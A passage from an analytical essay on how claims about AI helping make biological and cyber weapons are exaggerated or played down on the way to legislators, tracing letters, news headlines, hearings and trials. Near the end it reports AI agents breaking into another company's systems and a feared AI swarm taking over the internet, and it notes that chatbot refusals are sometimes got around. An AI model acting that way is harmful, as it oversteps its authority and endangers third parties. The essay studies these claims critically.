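Some scientists think the practical obstacle is low to begin with. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and four others at SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The argument draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and the unexpectedly high success rate in the cell task gives it some support. But experienced scientists may have forgotten how hard the basics were to learn, and only about one in 17 people at Active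 Site completed all three core tasks.

The 2024 review is now partly out of date. Its finding that studies showed no significant uplift no longer holds for answering questions or writing protocols. Its argument that information is only one of the things needed to make a weapon remains sound, and the laboratory trial supports it.

Evidence of how people have used AI in practice is harder to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which trained scientists had used Claude for biological research that worried the company (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Most of the trials, by contrast, studied novices. Without a comparison, nobody can tell from such cases how much the AI contributed.

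### Biological design tools

Besides chatbots, biosecurity specialists worry about biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as protein and DNA sequences. These tools can, for example, predict a protein's shape or suggest new proteins. They might help an expert make something new, whereas a chatbot might help an unskilled person do what experts already know how to do.

There is much less evidence about misuse of these tools. In a widely cited 2022 study, drug-design software proposed toxic molecules, but only on a computer. Peppin and colleagues stressed that the tools often worked less well in practice than their reputation suggests. Even the protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold were less useful for some drug research than structures measured by experiment. This evidence dates from 2024 or earlier. The tools are also hard for non-specialists to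 use, as Transformer's reporter found despite having a doctorate in neuroscience. Chatbots may remove this obstacle by running the tools for users and explaining the results. Most of the tools are freely available without safeguards.

### Cyberweapons

Tests of cyber capability are more realistic, because an AI system can attack a practice network by itself, without any laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks by late 2025, up from under 9% in late 2023. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete at least one task normally requiring more than ten years of experience. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, but models still usually failed at the later stages of a long attack on a simulated network.

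Those results cover models released up to October 2025. If models have kept improving at that rate, the results understate what the models of December 2026 can do. A practice network may also lack the defenders who would respond to a real attack. But researchers can at least compare their tests with many real cyberattacks, successful and failed. There have been too few biological attacks to make the same comparison in biology.

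### What a careful expert could say in December 2026

No public study shows whether AI can enable a novice to make a biological weapon. The best AI models answer practical questions about virology better than most virologists, and they help people without training to answer such questions and to write workable laboratory instructions. The largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, found no clear increase in the number of novices who completed the work, but it could have missed a doubling. Today's models make fewer of the mistakes that held those novices back, so they probably help more, though we don't know how much. People who already have training may benefit most.

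## How do warnings about AI-enabled weapons grow on the way to legislators?

Few legislators read studies of AI and biology. They hear about them from people who have read the studies or someone else's summary. As a claim passes from one person to the next, it is fairly easy to track its hedges, its time frame, the comparison it makes (AI with virologists, for example, or AI with a search engine) and the source it names. Three claims that reached Congress or the White House are documented well enough to trace: that AI outperforms virologists, that it can invent chemical weapons, and that it will soon give terrorists the knowledge they have lacked.

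### From a test score to a senator

The claim about virologists began in spring 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts who took SecureBio's test of practical laboratory questions. It reached a much larger audience through an open letter of 4 June 2026 calling on legislators to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. The full text appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with another think tank, the Institute for Progress. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did DNA manufacturers, biologists and former security officials, including Richard Danzig, who had organised the Pentagon's briefings on bioterrorism in the 1990s.

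The signatories wrote that AI systems "now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures", which is close to the test result. They kept the word "questions", so a careful reader would not think that AI had beaten virologists at laboratory work. But they left out that the model had outperformed 94% of the experts, not all of them. They also didn't name the test or SecureBio, even though SecureBio's executive director signed the letter, so readers had no easy way to find out that the experts had scored only about 22%.

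In the next sentence of the letter, the signatories called the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed", but said the trend was hard to dispute. They saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers between bad actors and biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". That was a fair summary of the research in mid-2026. They also pointed out that the case for screening DNA orders did not depend on any particular view of AI. These hedges may have been needed to attract such a broad range of signatories, who included Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and people who run AI companies.

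By the next day, some coverage had left out the mixed evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reported the letter for Fortune under a headline in which the executives warned Congress that "AI is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". The executives had written that barriers to knowledge could erode in the future, but the headline presented AI as already making it too easy to produce the weapons themselves.

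The article was more careful than its headline. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted the "real possibility" sentence in full and added a base rate that the letter lacked, which is that biological agents account for 0.02% of all historical terrorist attacks. But the article omitted the mixed evidence and the comparison with virologists. Editors usually write headlines, so a claim can change twice in a single news story, first in the reporter's text and then in the headline, and many readers see only the headline.

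A week later, the technology site SlashGear published *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026). It linked to the Fortune story and kept the phrase "too easy", but its headline called the bioweapons "AI-Created". The article's metadata credits the idea for the story to Marfeel, a company that tracks what online readers click on. Further down, Williams noted that opinions differ on how quickly the danger is growing, and wrote that AI can help users perform specialised biological tasks "at levels approaching experienced scientists". This claim is weaker than the letter's in that "approaching" is less than "outperform", but stronger in that it concerns performing tasks rather than answering questions about them.

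Other outlets made smaller changes. Quartz (2026) replaced "erode" with "dismantle". The Decoder, a German technology site, wrote that AI's lead over virologists was "raising the risk of misuse", although the signatories had called the evidence on that point mixed. It also listed the cryptographer Martin Hellman as a Nobel laureate, when his prize was the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. That error made the warning's sources seem slightly more prestigious, and Kasperson and colleagues suggested in 1988 that a prestigious source can make up for weak facts.

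The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* shows that a short news story can include the hedge. It reported that the letter stopped short of claiming an immediate threat, and quoted the words "genuinely mixed". But its opening sentence says AI is already "eroding" the barriers, so anyone who read only that sentence came away with the stronger version of the warning.

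On 24 June, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) of Georgia cited the letter when he wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ossoff quoted the "real possibility" sentence accurately and gave its source in a footnote. He left out the mixed evidence, but he also left out the comparison with virologists, the most striking evidence the signatories had offered, so his version was not stronger in every respect.

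Ossoff then added a claim that the signatories had not made, that AI "is now capable of developing synthetic nucleic acid". AI can design a DNA sequence, but a company or a machine still has to make the molecule. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, distinguishes these two steps. Ossoff's sentence does not, which weakens his own argument, because the screening he wanted takes place between them.

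He did not need the exaggeration, because his best point was reasonable regardless of AI. He pointed out that a May 2025 presidential order had given Kratsios's office 90 days to revise or replace the government's screening rules, and more than 400 days had passed.

| Version | Hedge | Time frame | Comparison | Source named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test, 2025 | Covers written questions only | Models of early 2025 | o3 outscored 94% of experts | SecureBio |
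| Open letter, 4 June 2026 | "Genuinely mixed" and "real possibility" | High scores now, erosion possibly later | AI outperforms virologists on questions | None for the scores |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, 5 June | Keeps "real possibility", drops "mixed" | Already happening, in the headline | Dropped | The letter |
| The Deep Dive | Keeps both | Already happening, in the opening | Kept | The letter |
| Williams, 12 June | Opinions differ on the pace | Already happening, in the headline | AI helps with tasks at close to expert level | "Tech leaders" and unnamed studies |
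| Ossoff, 24 June | Keeps "real possibility", drops "mixed" | AI is "now capable" | Dropped | The letter and two studies |

### Forty thousand molecules

One of the two studies in Ossoff's footnotes, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, was already four years old. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Urbina worked for a small company whose software proposes new drugs and normally avoids toxic compounds. For a Swiss government laboratory's conference on the misuse of new technology, the researchers had the software look for toxic compounds instead. In less than six hours it listed about 40,000 molecules that it rated dangerous enough to be of concern, including known chemical warfare agents as well as new molecules.

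Nobody made any of the molecules. The ratings were predictions, and the researchers did not find out how many were correct or how many of the compounds a chemist could produce. The researchers were also professionals using their own company's software. They did not test whether a novice could have done the same, or whether a trained chemist could have found equally dangerous compounds without AI, so the study did not measure uplift. It did show that software built to avoid toxicity can be used to seek it, which the researchers admitted they had never considered.

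The Verge, a technology site, reported in its headline that AI had suggested 40,000 new possible chemical weapons in six hours. The headline kept the hedge "possible", but "new" was wrong because the list included known agents.

Ossoff's letter to Kratsios cites the study, with the words "Recent studies show", as evidence that people can retrain AI models "to create molecules designed for toxicity". This is defensible if "create" means "design", but the letter does not mention that the molecules existed only on a computer or that the work predated ChatGPT. The study also fits the letter's subject badly, because Urbina's molecules were ordinary chemicals, not DNA, and DNA screening would not stop anyone from making them.

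In the other study, published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders could miss some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They worked with the suppliers to improve the software. Ossoff mentioned that AI could design such proteins but not that the researchers had largely repaired the weakness, even though the study's title begins with the word "Strengthening".

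The Congressional Research Service made the same general point more cautiously. Its analysts wrote that "some researchers argue" that people may misuse AI to produce compounds of concern, and warned that AI-generated biological designs "may not be viable". Legislators were the audience for this version too, so they do not lack careful accounts, but a cautious two-page briefing is less likely to make the news than a letter from famous executives.

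### Footnotes that lead to the same place

A claim can also grow when its references look stronger than they are. In late 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, an essay about a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The paper argued that some future AI models might be too dangerous to release openly, for anyone to download and modify. 1a3orn looked up each of the paper's references on biological risk to check the evidence behind it.

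According to the essay, the references led back to two sources. One was Anthropic's statements about its own tests, whose data outsiders could not see. The other was the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, which had no comparison group. Several papers cited the exercise or one another. 1a3orn called this an illusion of evidence, because a reader who counted footnotes would have greatly overestimated how much there was.

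The policy paper's defenders have two good replies, but neither makes the classroom exercise better evidence. One is that the paper's argument was mainly about future models, which nobody can test yet. The other is that companies have reason to withhold the details of an alarming test, because those details might help an attacker. Writers who are making a forecast can say so and explain their reasoning, instead of adding footnotes that make it look like a finding.

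Later research partly supported both sides. The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024 detected no significant effect, so 1a3orn was right that the evidence at the time was thin. By 2026, newer models were clearly helping novices with some written tasks, as the policy paper had warned.

### The test tubes and the forecast of 2023

*Bioweapon.AI*, a long 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with Rocco Casagrande briefing White House officials on AI and biological weapons in the spring of 2023. Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, ran Gryphon Scientific, the contractor that worked on several of the early chatbot studies. He brought a small black box holding a dozen test tubes of ingredients that, "correctly assembled, had the potential to start a pandemic", and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

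That account includes the qualification "correctly assembled", which covers nearly everything difficult about the task. The box showed that a specialist could get a plausible list from a chatbot and obtain the items on it, but not whether an untrained person could do anything with them. Defense Secretary Cohen used a bag of sugar as a similar prop, though he attached a greatly inflated death toll to it.

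A few months later, in July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a Senate subcommittee a warning that included more of its conditions. Kasperowicz's *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* reported his explanation that some steps in making a biological weapon require "knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks". Amodei based this on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. He told the senators that AI systems could already supply some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued, he said, there was a substantial risk that they would supply all of them within two to three years, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

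This warning was much better than "not if but when" because it included a date, a condition and an admission of what AI could not yet do. But Anthropic did not publish the details of the study, so the senators had to take it on trust. Gryphon had tested Anthropic's models, so the two warnings of 2023 were probably not independent either. The White House and the Senate may have been hearing partly about the same work, much as Clinton had heard his own officials' fears repeated by a novelist.

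*Bioweapon.AI* soon repeated the forecast without its date. It quotes a line from Amodei's testimony about AI widening "the range of actors" who could carry out a large biological attack, but introduces it with the bracketed words "AI has the potential to". Readers do not learn that Amodei was speaking in 2023 about the models of 2025 and 2026, so they cannot check the forecast.

Amodei's forecast was for July 2025 to July 2026, so it can now be checked, at least partly. About a year after he made it, Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (August 2024) reported that experts from OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere thought the language models of the day did not increase the risk of a biological weapon. By May 2025, Anthropic later explained, the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that its best model would help people with basic scientific training to develop one.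 *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's policy, describes the company's 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "likely" crossing the threshold for significant help with known weapons.

On knowledge, Amodei's forecast was roughly right and roughly on time. It is less clear whether many more people can now carry out an attack. Active Site's trial found no clear gain for beginners in the laboratory, and no comparable trial has tested the models released since mid-2025. No AI-assisted biological attack is known to have killed many people, but this does not refute the forecast, which was about what attackers would be able to do, not whether anyone would try. Amodei also made the forecast conditional on a lack of safeguards, and the companies have since added some. The forecast is therefore about as hard to refute as Clinton's 1999 prediction.

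*Bioweapon.AI* also presents the later evidence as stronger than it was. It says Anthropic's trials found that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53, "enough to trigger" the company's stricter safeguards. Anthropic had called the decision a precaution because it could not rule out that the safeguards were needed, but the essay treats the need as an established finding.

Amodei returned to the subject in an essay in early 2026. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quoted his judgement that the risk of a major attack was "serious" and that such an attack could cause millions of casualties. The quotation was accurate, but it left out that Amodei was adding up the chances across millions of people and a few years, and that he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became possible. His own claim had also changed since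 2023, when he told the Senate what AI might make possible. He was now estimating whether someone would do it, which also requires a threat assessment.

### Witnesses and members in December 2025

On 17 December 2025, Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified at a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI and biology. Her centre grew out of the one that Johns Hopkins opened during the bioterrorism scare. In her written testimony, Pannu (2025) told members that AI "may play an increasing role" in serious biological risks "in the coming years". She reported that some models outperformed expert virologists on SecureBio's test, and in the same passage described other tests on which AI still fell short of human experts. She wrote that design tools trained on biological data had "significant performance limitations". The centre had been blunter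 in a policy brief that April, describing the present risks as "low" (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

Two of Pannu's statements were less precise than the rest. She wrote that uplift "increases the number of users capable of carrying out a bioweapons attack", which assumes the effect that researchers are trying to measure and makes the danger sound more certain than the evidence supported. She also told members that the latest chatbots refuse questions about biological weapons, but she didn't add in that passage that people sometimes get around the refusals, so the danger sounds better controlled than it is.

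Representative Yvette Clarke (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, used much stronger language in her opening statement. She warned that the country was unprepared for any pandemic, whether from a natural virus or "a virus created by Artificial Intelligence". She added that history had shown it was "not a matter of if there will be another pandemic, but when", a formula Bill Patrick had used in 1995.

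For pandemics in general the formula is sound, since there have been several in the past century. But Clarke added that it made no difference whether the virus was natural or the work of AI. This gives a kind of virus that has never caused an outbreak the same certainty as one that has caused many. The witness's "may" and "in the coming years" are gone. (Clarke wrote her statement before the hearing, so she was not misquoting Pannu. She was giving her own version of a claim that both had taken from elsewhere.)

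In most of her statement, though, she attacked the Trump administration's record on vaccines, research funding and health insurance, and she contrasted the "AI threats of tomorrow" with "the public health crises of today". She was using AI to make an argument about public health more vivid, not campaigning for a law on AI. Frank Pallone (2025), the full committee's senior Democrat, opened with health insurance and hospital closures.

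Republican members were calmer. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025), the chairman, John Joyce, spoke of the "extraordinary promise" of AI in medicine before asking whether existing safeguards were adequate. Dan Crenshaw said the hearing had covered "all sorts of scary things" and wanted to hear about "the good parts". Russ Fulcher took the threats for granted when he asked which parts of the president's order would "stop these threats". Pannu answered by explaining what Congress could still do about DNA screening.

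These excerpts come from the Republican majority's press release, which includes no questions from Democrats, and the Democrats' statements come from their own website. Neither source is a fair sample of what members said that day. Still, they offer little evidence that legislators routinely exaggerate what experts tell them. Clarke did so in passing, and most of the others were talking about something else.

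Coverage of another hearing that day, on AI and cybersecurity, was more dramatic. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) said that members of Congress "know" AI is about to push American cybersecurity "off a cliff". Its next lines reported warnings from AI companies and security researchers that the models' abilities had reached "an inflection point". The journalist had presented a prediction as something legislators knew.

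### Bill Gates's letter

The most recent warning came from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who published *My open letter to Congress about AI* on 4 December 2026. He proposes seven steps for the incoming Congress's first 100 days and tells members that it is "impossible to overstate" AI's impact, good and bad.

Gates had been warning about AI and bioterrorism all year, and the harm described in news stories had grown. In January, Pringle (2026) reported a danger "akin to the COVID pandemic" in *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*. By the end of September, Osmonbekov (2026) gave a figure about fifty times common estimates of the pandemic's death toll in *'A billion deaths'*. Both stories, published in Fortune, are vulnerability assessments because they describe how bad an attack might be. The larger number does not mean that anyone thought an attack had become fifty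 times more likely.

Gates's letter was milder than "a billion deaths". In it, he warned that AI "can also help bad actors attack Americans at an unprecedented scale" (Faisal, 2026, *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*). As evidence, he cited Anthropic's September report on the five cases of worrying biological research.

News organisations had already differed in how they covered that report. Anthropic called the people involved "working scientists" and did not "assert that they intended harm", as the Congressional Research Service told Congress. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) both kept the word "possible" in their headlines. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds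 alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* left it out, and its first sentence describes researchers using the models "to develop biological weapons", an accusation Anthropic had declined to make against the five sets of scientists.

Even outlets with the same owner described the cases differently. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* said that the company was not alleging any intent to cause harm. Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) described the foreigners as "plotting virus experiments", and "plotting", unlike "planning", implies that intent. The physician Céline Gounder understated the cases in her subtitle, calling them "five concerning chats", although one of the researchers had worked with Claude for weeks.

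Part of the report's hedge survived in Gates's letter. Faisal says the five cases "could support biological weapons development", which is close to Anthropic's wording. But Faisal calls the scientists "actors" and does not mention that Anthropic alleged no intent.

Gates was less guarded about cyberattacks. He predicted "a huge increase in sophisticated cyberattacks" from tools such as ARTEX, an open-source program that searches computer systems for weaknesses. He had better grounds for this warning, because investigators had already linked ARTEX to the hacking of major South Korean banks and the FBI had issued an alert about its use against American targets. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that Gates had also just told an audience he expected significant cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years. That prediction may prove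 wrong, but people can check it because it gives a frequency.

Reports that quoted Gates correctly still differed in how much prominence they gave to biological weapons in his letter. Faisal described the seven steps as "centred on" biosecurity and cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, listed all seven, with stronger cyber and biological defences last, after jobs, public services and children's AI companions. Fried's summary of the main recommendations left those defences out and mentioned biological risks only in a sentence about cooperation with other countries.

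### Which changes recur

The most frequent change in these examples is a shift from the future to the present. A warning that AI may erode barriers becomes a claim that AI is eroding them, and then that weapons are too easy to make. The verbs also tend to describe actions closer to an attack. SecureBio's test measured answers to questions, but in later versions of the claim AI assists with tasks, designs molecules and finally creates weapons. Comparisons are more likely to be dropped than exaggerated, and without them uplift is impossible to judge. The names of famous people also replace the names of studies.

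A hedge's position seems to affect whether it gets repeated. Quiroz-Gutierrez, The Deep Dive, The Decoder and Ossoff all quoted the open letter's sentence containing "a real possibility". Quiroz-Gutierrez and Ossoff both left out the sentence before it, which contains "genuinely mixed". A writer who quotes a whole sentence keeps the hedges in it, but can easily omit the sentences around it. The signatories might have done better to put the mixed evidence and the real possibility in one sentence, though nobody has tested whether that works.

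These examples cannot show how often warnings grow, because they are well-known claims with written records, and frightening headlines are easier to find than dull ones. Even so, the examples include several careful versions. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to randomly sample everything published about a set of studies, including articles that nobody shared. People who did not know the purpose of the research would then compare each version with its source, and the researchers would count the warnings that shrank as well as those that grew.

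## How do such warnings get played down?

Early in 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial in which chatbots gave no statistically significant help to people planning a biological attack. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, soon cited both trials to argue that experts had changed their minds about the danger.

ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* describes an "about-face" among experts. In 2023, they had warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", a phrase from a Vox headline. According to ITIF, they then studied the question more closely and concluded that chatbots did not significantly increase anyone's ability to carry out an attack. ITIF also quoted a commission set up by Congress that had found no significant increase in risk. ITIF advised policymakers to avoid "knee-jerk reactions"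 and described a ban on openly released models, which some experts had wanted, as a severe overreaction.

### From "no difference found" to "no risk"

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a 2024 RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest reported a null result, meaning that they detected no effect. Their main comparison involved 12 teams of three people. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a chatbot. The teams with chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, a gap that chance could easily produce. No team wrote a plan good enough to carry out, and the researchers concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the chatbots of mid-2023. But they cautioned that they had not measured how far beyond.

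RAND's publicity went much further than the trial's result, which was that a few teams' written plans showed no difference. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), in RAND's newsletter, said that the models were "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" and that this suggested today's models "do not increase the operational risk".

The newsletter kept the word "today's". ITIF quoted a similar RAND sentence about the "current generation" of models, but left out that limit when it summarised what experts now believed. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) warned that RAND's conclusion might be an overstatement, because the trial covered only planning, but quoted what seems to be the same sentence without the words "current generation".

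RAND had not really reversed itself either. Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* preserves RAND's summary of its 2023 report, which found that AI could produce concerning text but left the practical effect to future research, which RAND did in the 2024 trial. ITIF also listed Dario Amodei's Senate testimony among the early warnings, and fairly included his condition and rough date. But he was forecasting for 2025 and 2026, so a trial of chatbots from 2023 could not refute his forecast.

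### What the trials could have detected

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. When a trial compares two equal groups of *n* people, a rule of thumb gives the smallest difference it has an 80% chance of detecting:

*smallest detectable difference ≈ 4 / √n standard deviations*

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. OpenAI tested biologists and students separately, with 25 people in each group, so the smallest difference it could detect was about 0.8 standard deviations. With an effect that large, the average person with AI would outscore about 79% of the people without it. To detect an effect a quarter as big, OpenAI would have needed about 400 people in each group.

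OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) acknowledges that the trial could detect only "very large effect sizes". OpenAI also measured many outcomes and applied a standard correction that makes each difference harder to call statistically significant. Without the correction, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant. Critics objected to the correction, though without one, a study that makes dozens of comparisons will probably find a few differences by luck. But OpenAI pointed out that in safety testing, missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm.

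RAND's trial was smaller. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, which is roughly how much chance alone would typically shift the gap between the two sets of teams. With only 12 teams, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement only if it was at least 3.1 times that, or about 1.4 points. The internet-only teams averaged 3.5, so the chatbots would have had to raise the average to about 4.9. The trial would have detected an improvement of 0.7 points less than a third of the time.

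The result is evidence against a very large effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. RAND could reasonably have told its subscribers that the chatbots of 2023 probably did not transform these teams' plans but might have improved them modestly.

The RAND trial also tested the chatbots with their safeguards on. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists had a special version that did not refuse, while the students had the ordinary one, and the biologists' scores rose more. The biologists' training may explain that difference, but refusals probably explain part of RAND's null result. If so, the result is a poor argument against requiring safeguards and weak evidence about openly released models, whose safeguards users can remove.

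### What ITIF got right

ITIF was right that the warnings of 2023 went further than the evidence supported. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* describes how the classroom exercise at MIT, which had no comparison group, was reported in *Science* and then by many other outlets. These reports helped bring the subject to the attention of heads of government. By November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had warned that AI could make it easier to build biological weapons, and President Biden had ordered a study of the risk. Neither step was unreasonable, but a ban on openly released models would have needed much better evidence.

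ITIF also welcomed the discussion's shift towards biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses. The signatories of the June 2026 open letter on DNA screening made a similar point, although many were much more worried about AI than ITIF was.

It was a mistake to treat the new results as settling the matter. RAND also published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), which took nearly the opposite view to the newsletter. They argued that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". Their evidence included examples of guidance from the models, but such examples can't show how much better users would do with a model than with a search engine. By 2025, anyone citing RAND could choose between an alarming conclusion and a reassuring one.

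People could misread the 2026 laboratory trial at Active Site in the same way. Hong and colleagues write in their summary that AI "did not substantially increase" the number of novices who completed the work, but their trial could easily have missed a doubling. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it (p = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups, but a legislator who hears only that AI made no difference will not know about it.

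One of the trial's authors interpreted it more carefully in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The author reported that several people had lowered their estimates of the current risk "somewhat" after seeing the result, which is a sensible response to a null result from a small trial. The author added that it would be a mistake to let the trial replace all other safety testing, and that four new leading models had come out while it was running. A null result about AI can be out of date before publication, and people may still quote it for years.

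### Results that outsiders cannot check

Researchers who study weapons have good reasons to keep some of their work secret. OpenAI published its scores and sample sizes but withheld the list of tasks and the scoring guide, because these materials might have helped an attacker. A legislator's staff could check the statistics, but not whether the tasks resembled what an attacker would need to do. RAND did not name the two chatbots it tested, so nobody outside RAND could repeat the trial with their successors.

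Secrecy can also remove a result from the debate. ITIF quoted Amodei's testimony but did not mention the unpublished Anthropic study behind it. By then, the public evidence consisted of two trials with null results and a company's word that it had found something worrying. Publication alone was reason to give the trials more weight, but secrecy had also biased the public evidence towards reassurance, since a company can publish a harmless result more freely than an alarming one.

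OpenAI's safety precautions also made its trial more likely to miss any help the chatbot gave. Every participant would learn something about making biological threats, so the company tried to keep the number of participants low. Larger trials would solve this problem but expose more people to the information.

Governments have sometimes known more than the public. Mouton and colleagues note that Biden's 2023 order required companies to report certain safety tests to the federal government, but did not require them to publish the results. While the order was in force, a legislator without access to the reports had to rely on an official's summary, and could not tell whether it left out something alarming or reassuring. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

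Secrecy can strengthen a warning as well as weaken it. After the defector Hussein Kamel described Iraq's weapons programme in 1995, the public heard the alarming part of his account years before the reassuring part. In both the Iraqi and the AI cases, the people who held the full record decided which part others could see. Independent testers could reduce this problem if they had access to the dangerous details and published everything else, including what they had expected to find. METR's author recommends recording predictions in advance, which makes it harder to present a surprising result as something everyone already knew.

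### Nothing has happened yet

In March 2024, Walsh pointed out that there were no reported cases of anyone using AI to misuse biology. Walsh concluded only that researchers could not measure the danger directly. Others might conclude from the same lack of reports that there is no danger, and whether they are right depends on how likely it is that a dangerous project would become known.

Suppose that the chance a secret weapons programme exists is *p*, and that investigators would discover it, if it existed, with probability *d*. If they look and find nothing, the chance that it exists becomes:

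*p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a weapons programme exists, and investigators then look for one and find nothing. If they would find nine out of ten such programmes, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would find only two out of ten, it falls to about 17%, which is hardly any reassurance, even though the record looks the same in both cases.

Western governments were in something like the second position regarding the Soviet Union. As Leitenberg recounts, the Soviet government had violated the Biological Weapons Convention since ratifying it in 1975 by building a huge secret programme. Outsiders discovered this only between 1989 and 1992. Much of what they learned came from defectors, first Vladimir Pasechnik, who fled to Britain in 1989, and then Ken Alibek.

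A warning sign came in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. Western governments had suspected a weapons programme for years but underestimated its size.

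Aum Shinrikyo's biological work, by contrast, went unnoticed because it failed. The cult spent four years trying to produce and spread two disease agents, but outsiders learned of this only after the Tokyo attack. A count of biological attacks made early in 1995 would have missed all ten of the cult's attempts in Tucker's tally. That omission would have made terrorists look less interested in biological weapons, and more competent with them, than they were.

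Unnoticed attempts are a problem for any base rate. Mouton and colleagues supported their null result with figures from the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Ten unnoticed attempts by a single group would equal more than a quarter of that total, though the database may include some of Aum Shinrikyo's. Mouton and colleagues also misstated the share as 0.0001%, when 36 out of 209,706 is about 0.017%, or roughly 170 times as much. Biological attacks are very rare on either figure, but a reader who copied the printed percentage would have understated the base rate by far more than most headlines have overstated the danger.

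The opposite error is to treat every lack of reported attacks as a sign of concealment. If the absence of an attack never counts against a warning, no evidence can, and the warning becomes as hard to test as "not if but when". Under the formula, a record without attacks counts against a warning in proportion to how well anyone was watching. AI companies can monitor how people use the models they host, which is how Anthropic found its five worrying cases in 2026. Nobody can monitor use in the same way when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

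### Trump and the "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, President Trump played down the danger more openly than any think tank had. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his social media post, which called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. Two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development of AI. He cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

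Trump's remark was about AI risk in general, not weapons. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) quotes another post mocking the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". The words "all other things bad" could cover biological weapons, but he did not mention them, so a report that he had called AI bioweapons a hoax would go beyond what he wrote. Still, the remark could weaken warnings about weapons. Someone who believes AI danger is a hoax has no reason to distinguish an AI takeover from a test of how well chatbots answer questions about viruses, though the evidence for the two is completely different.

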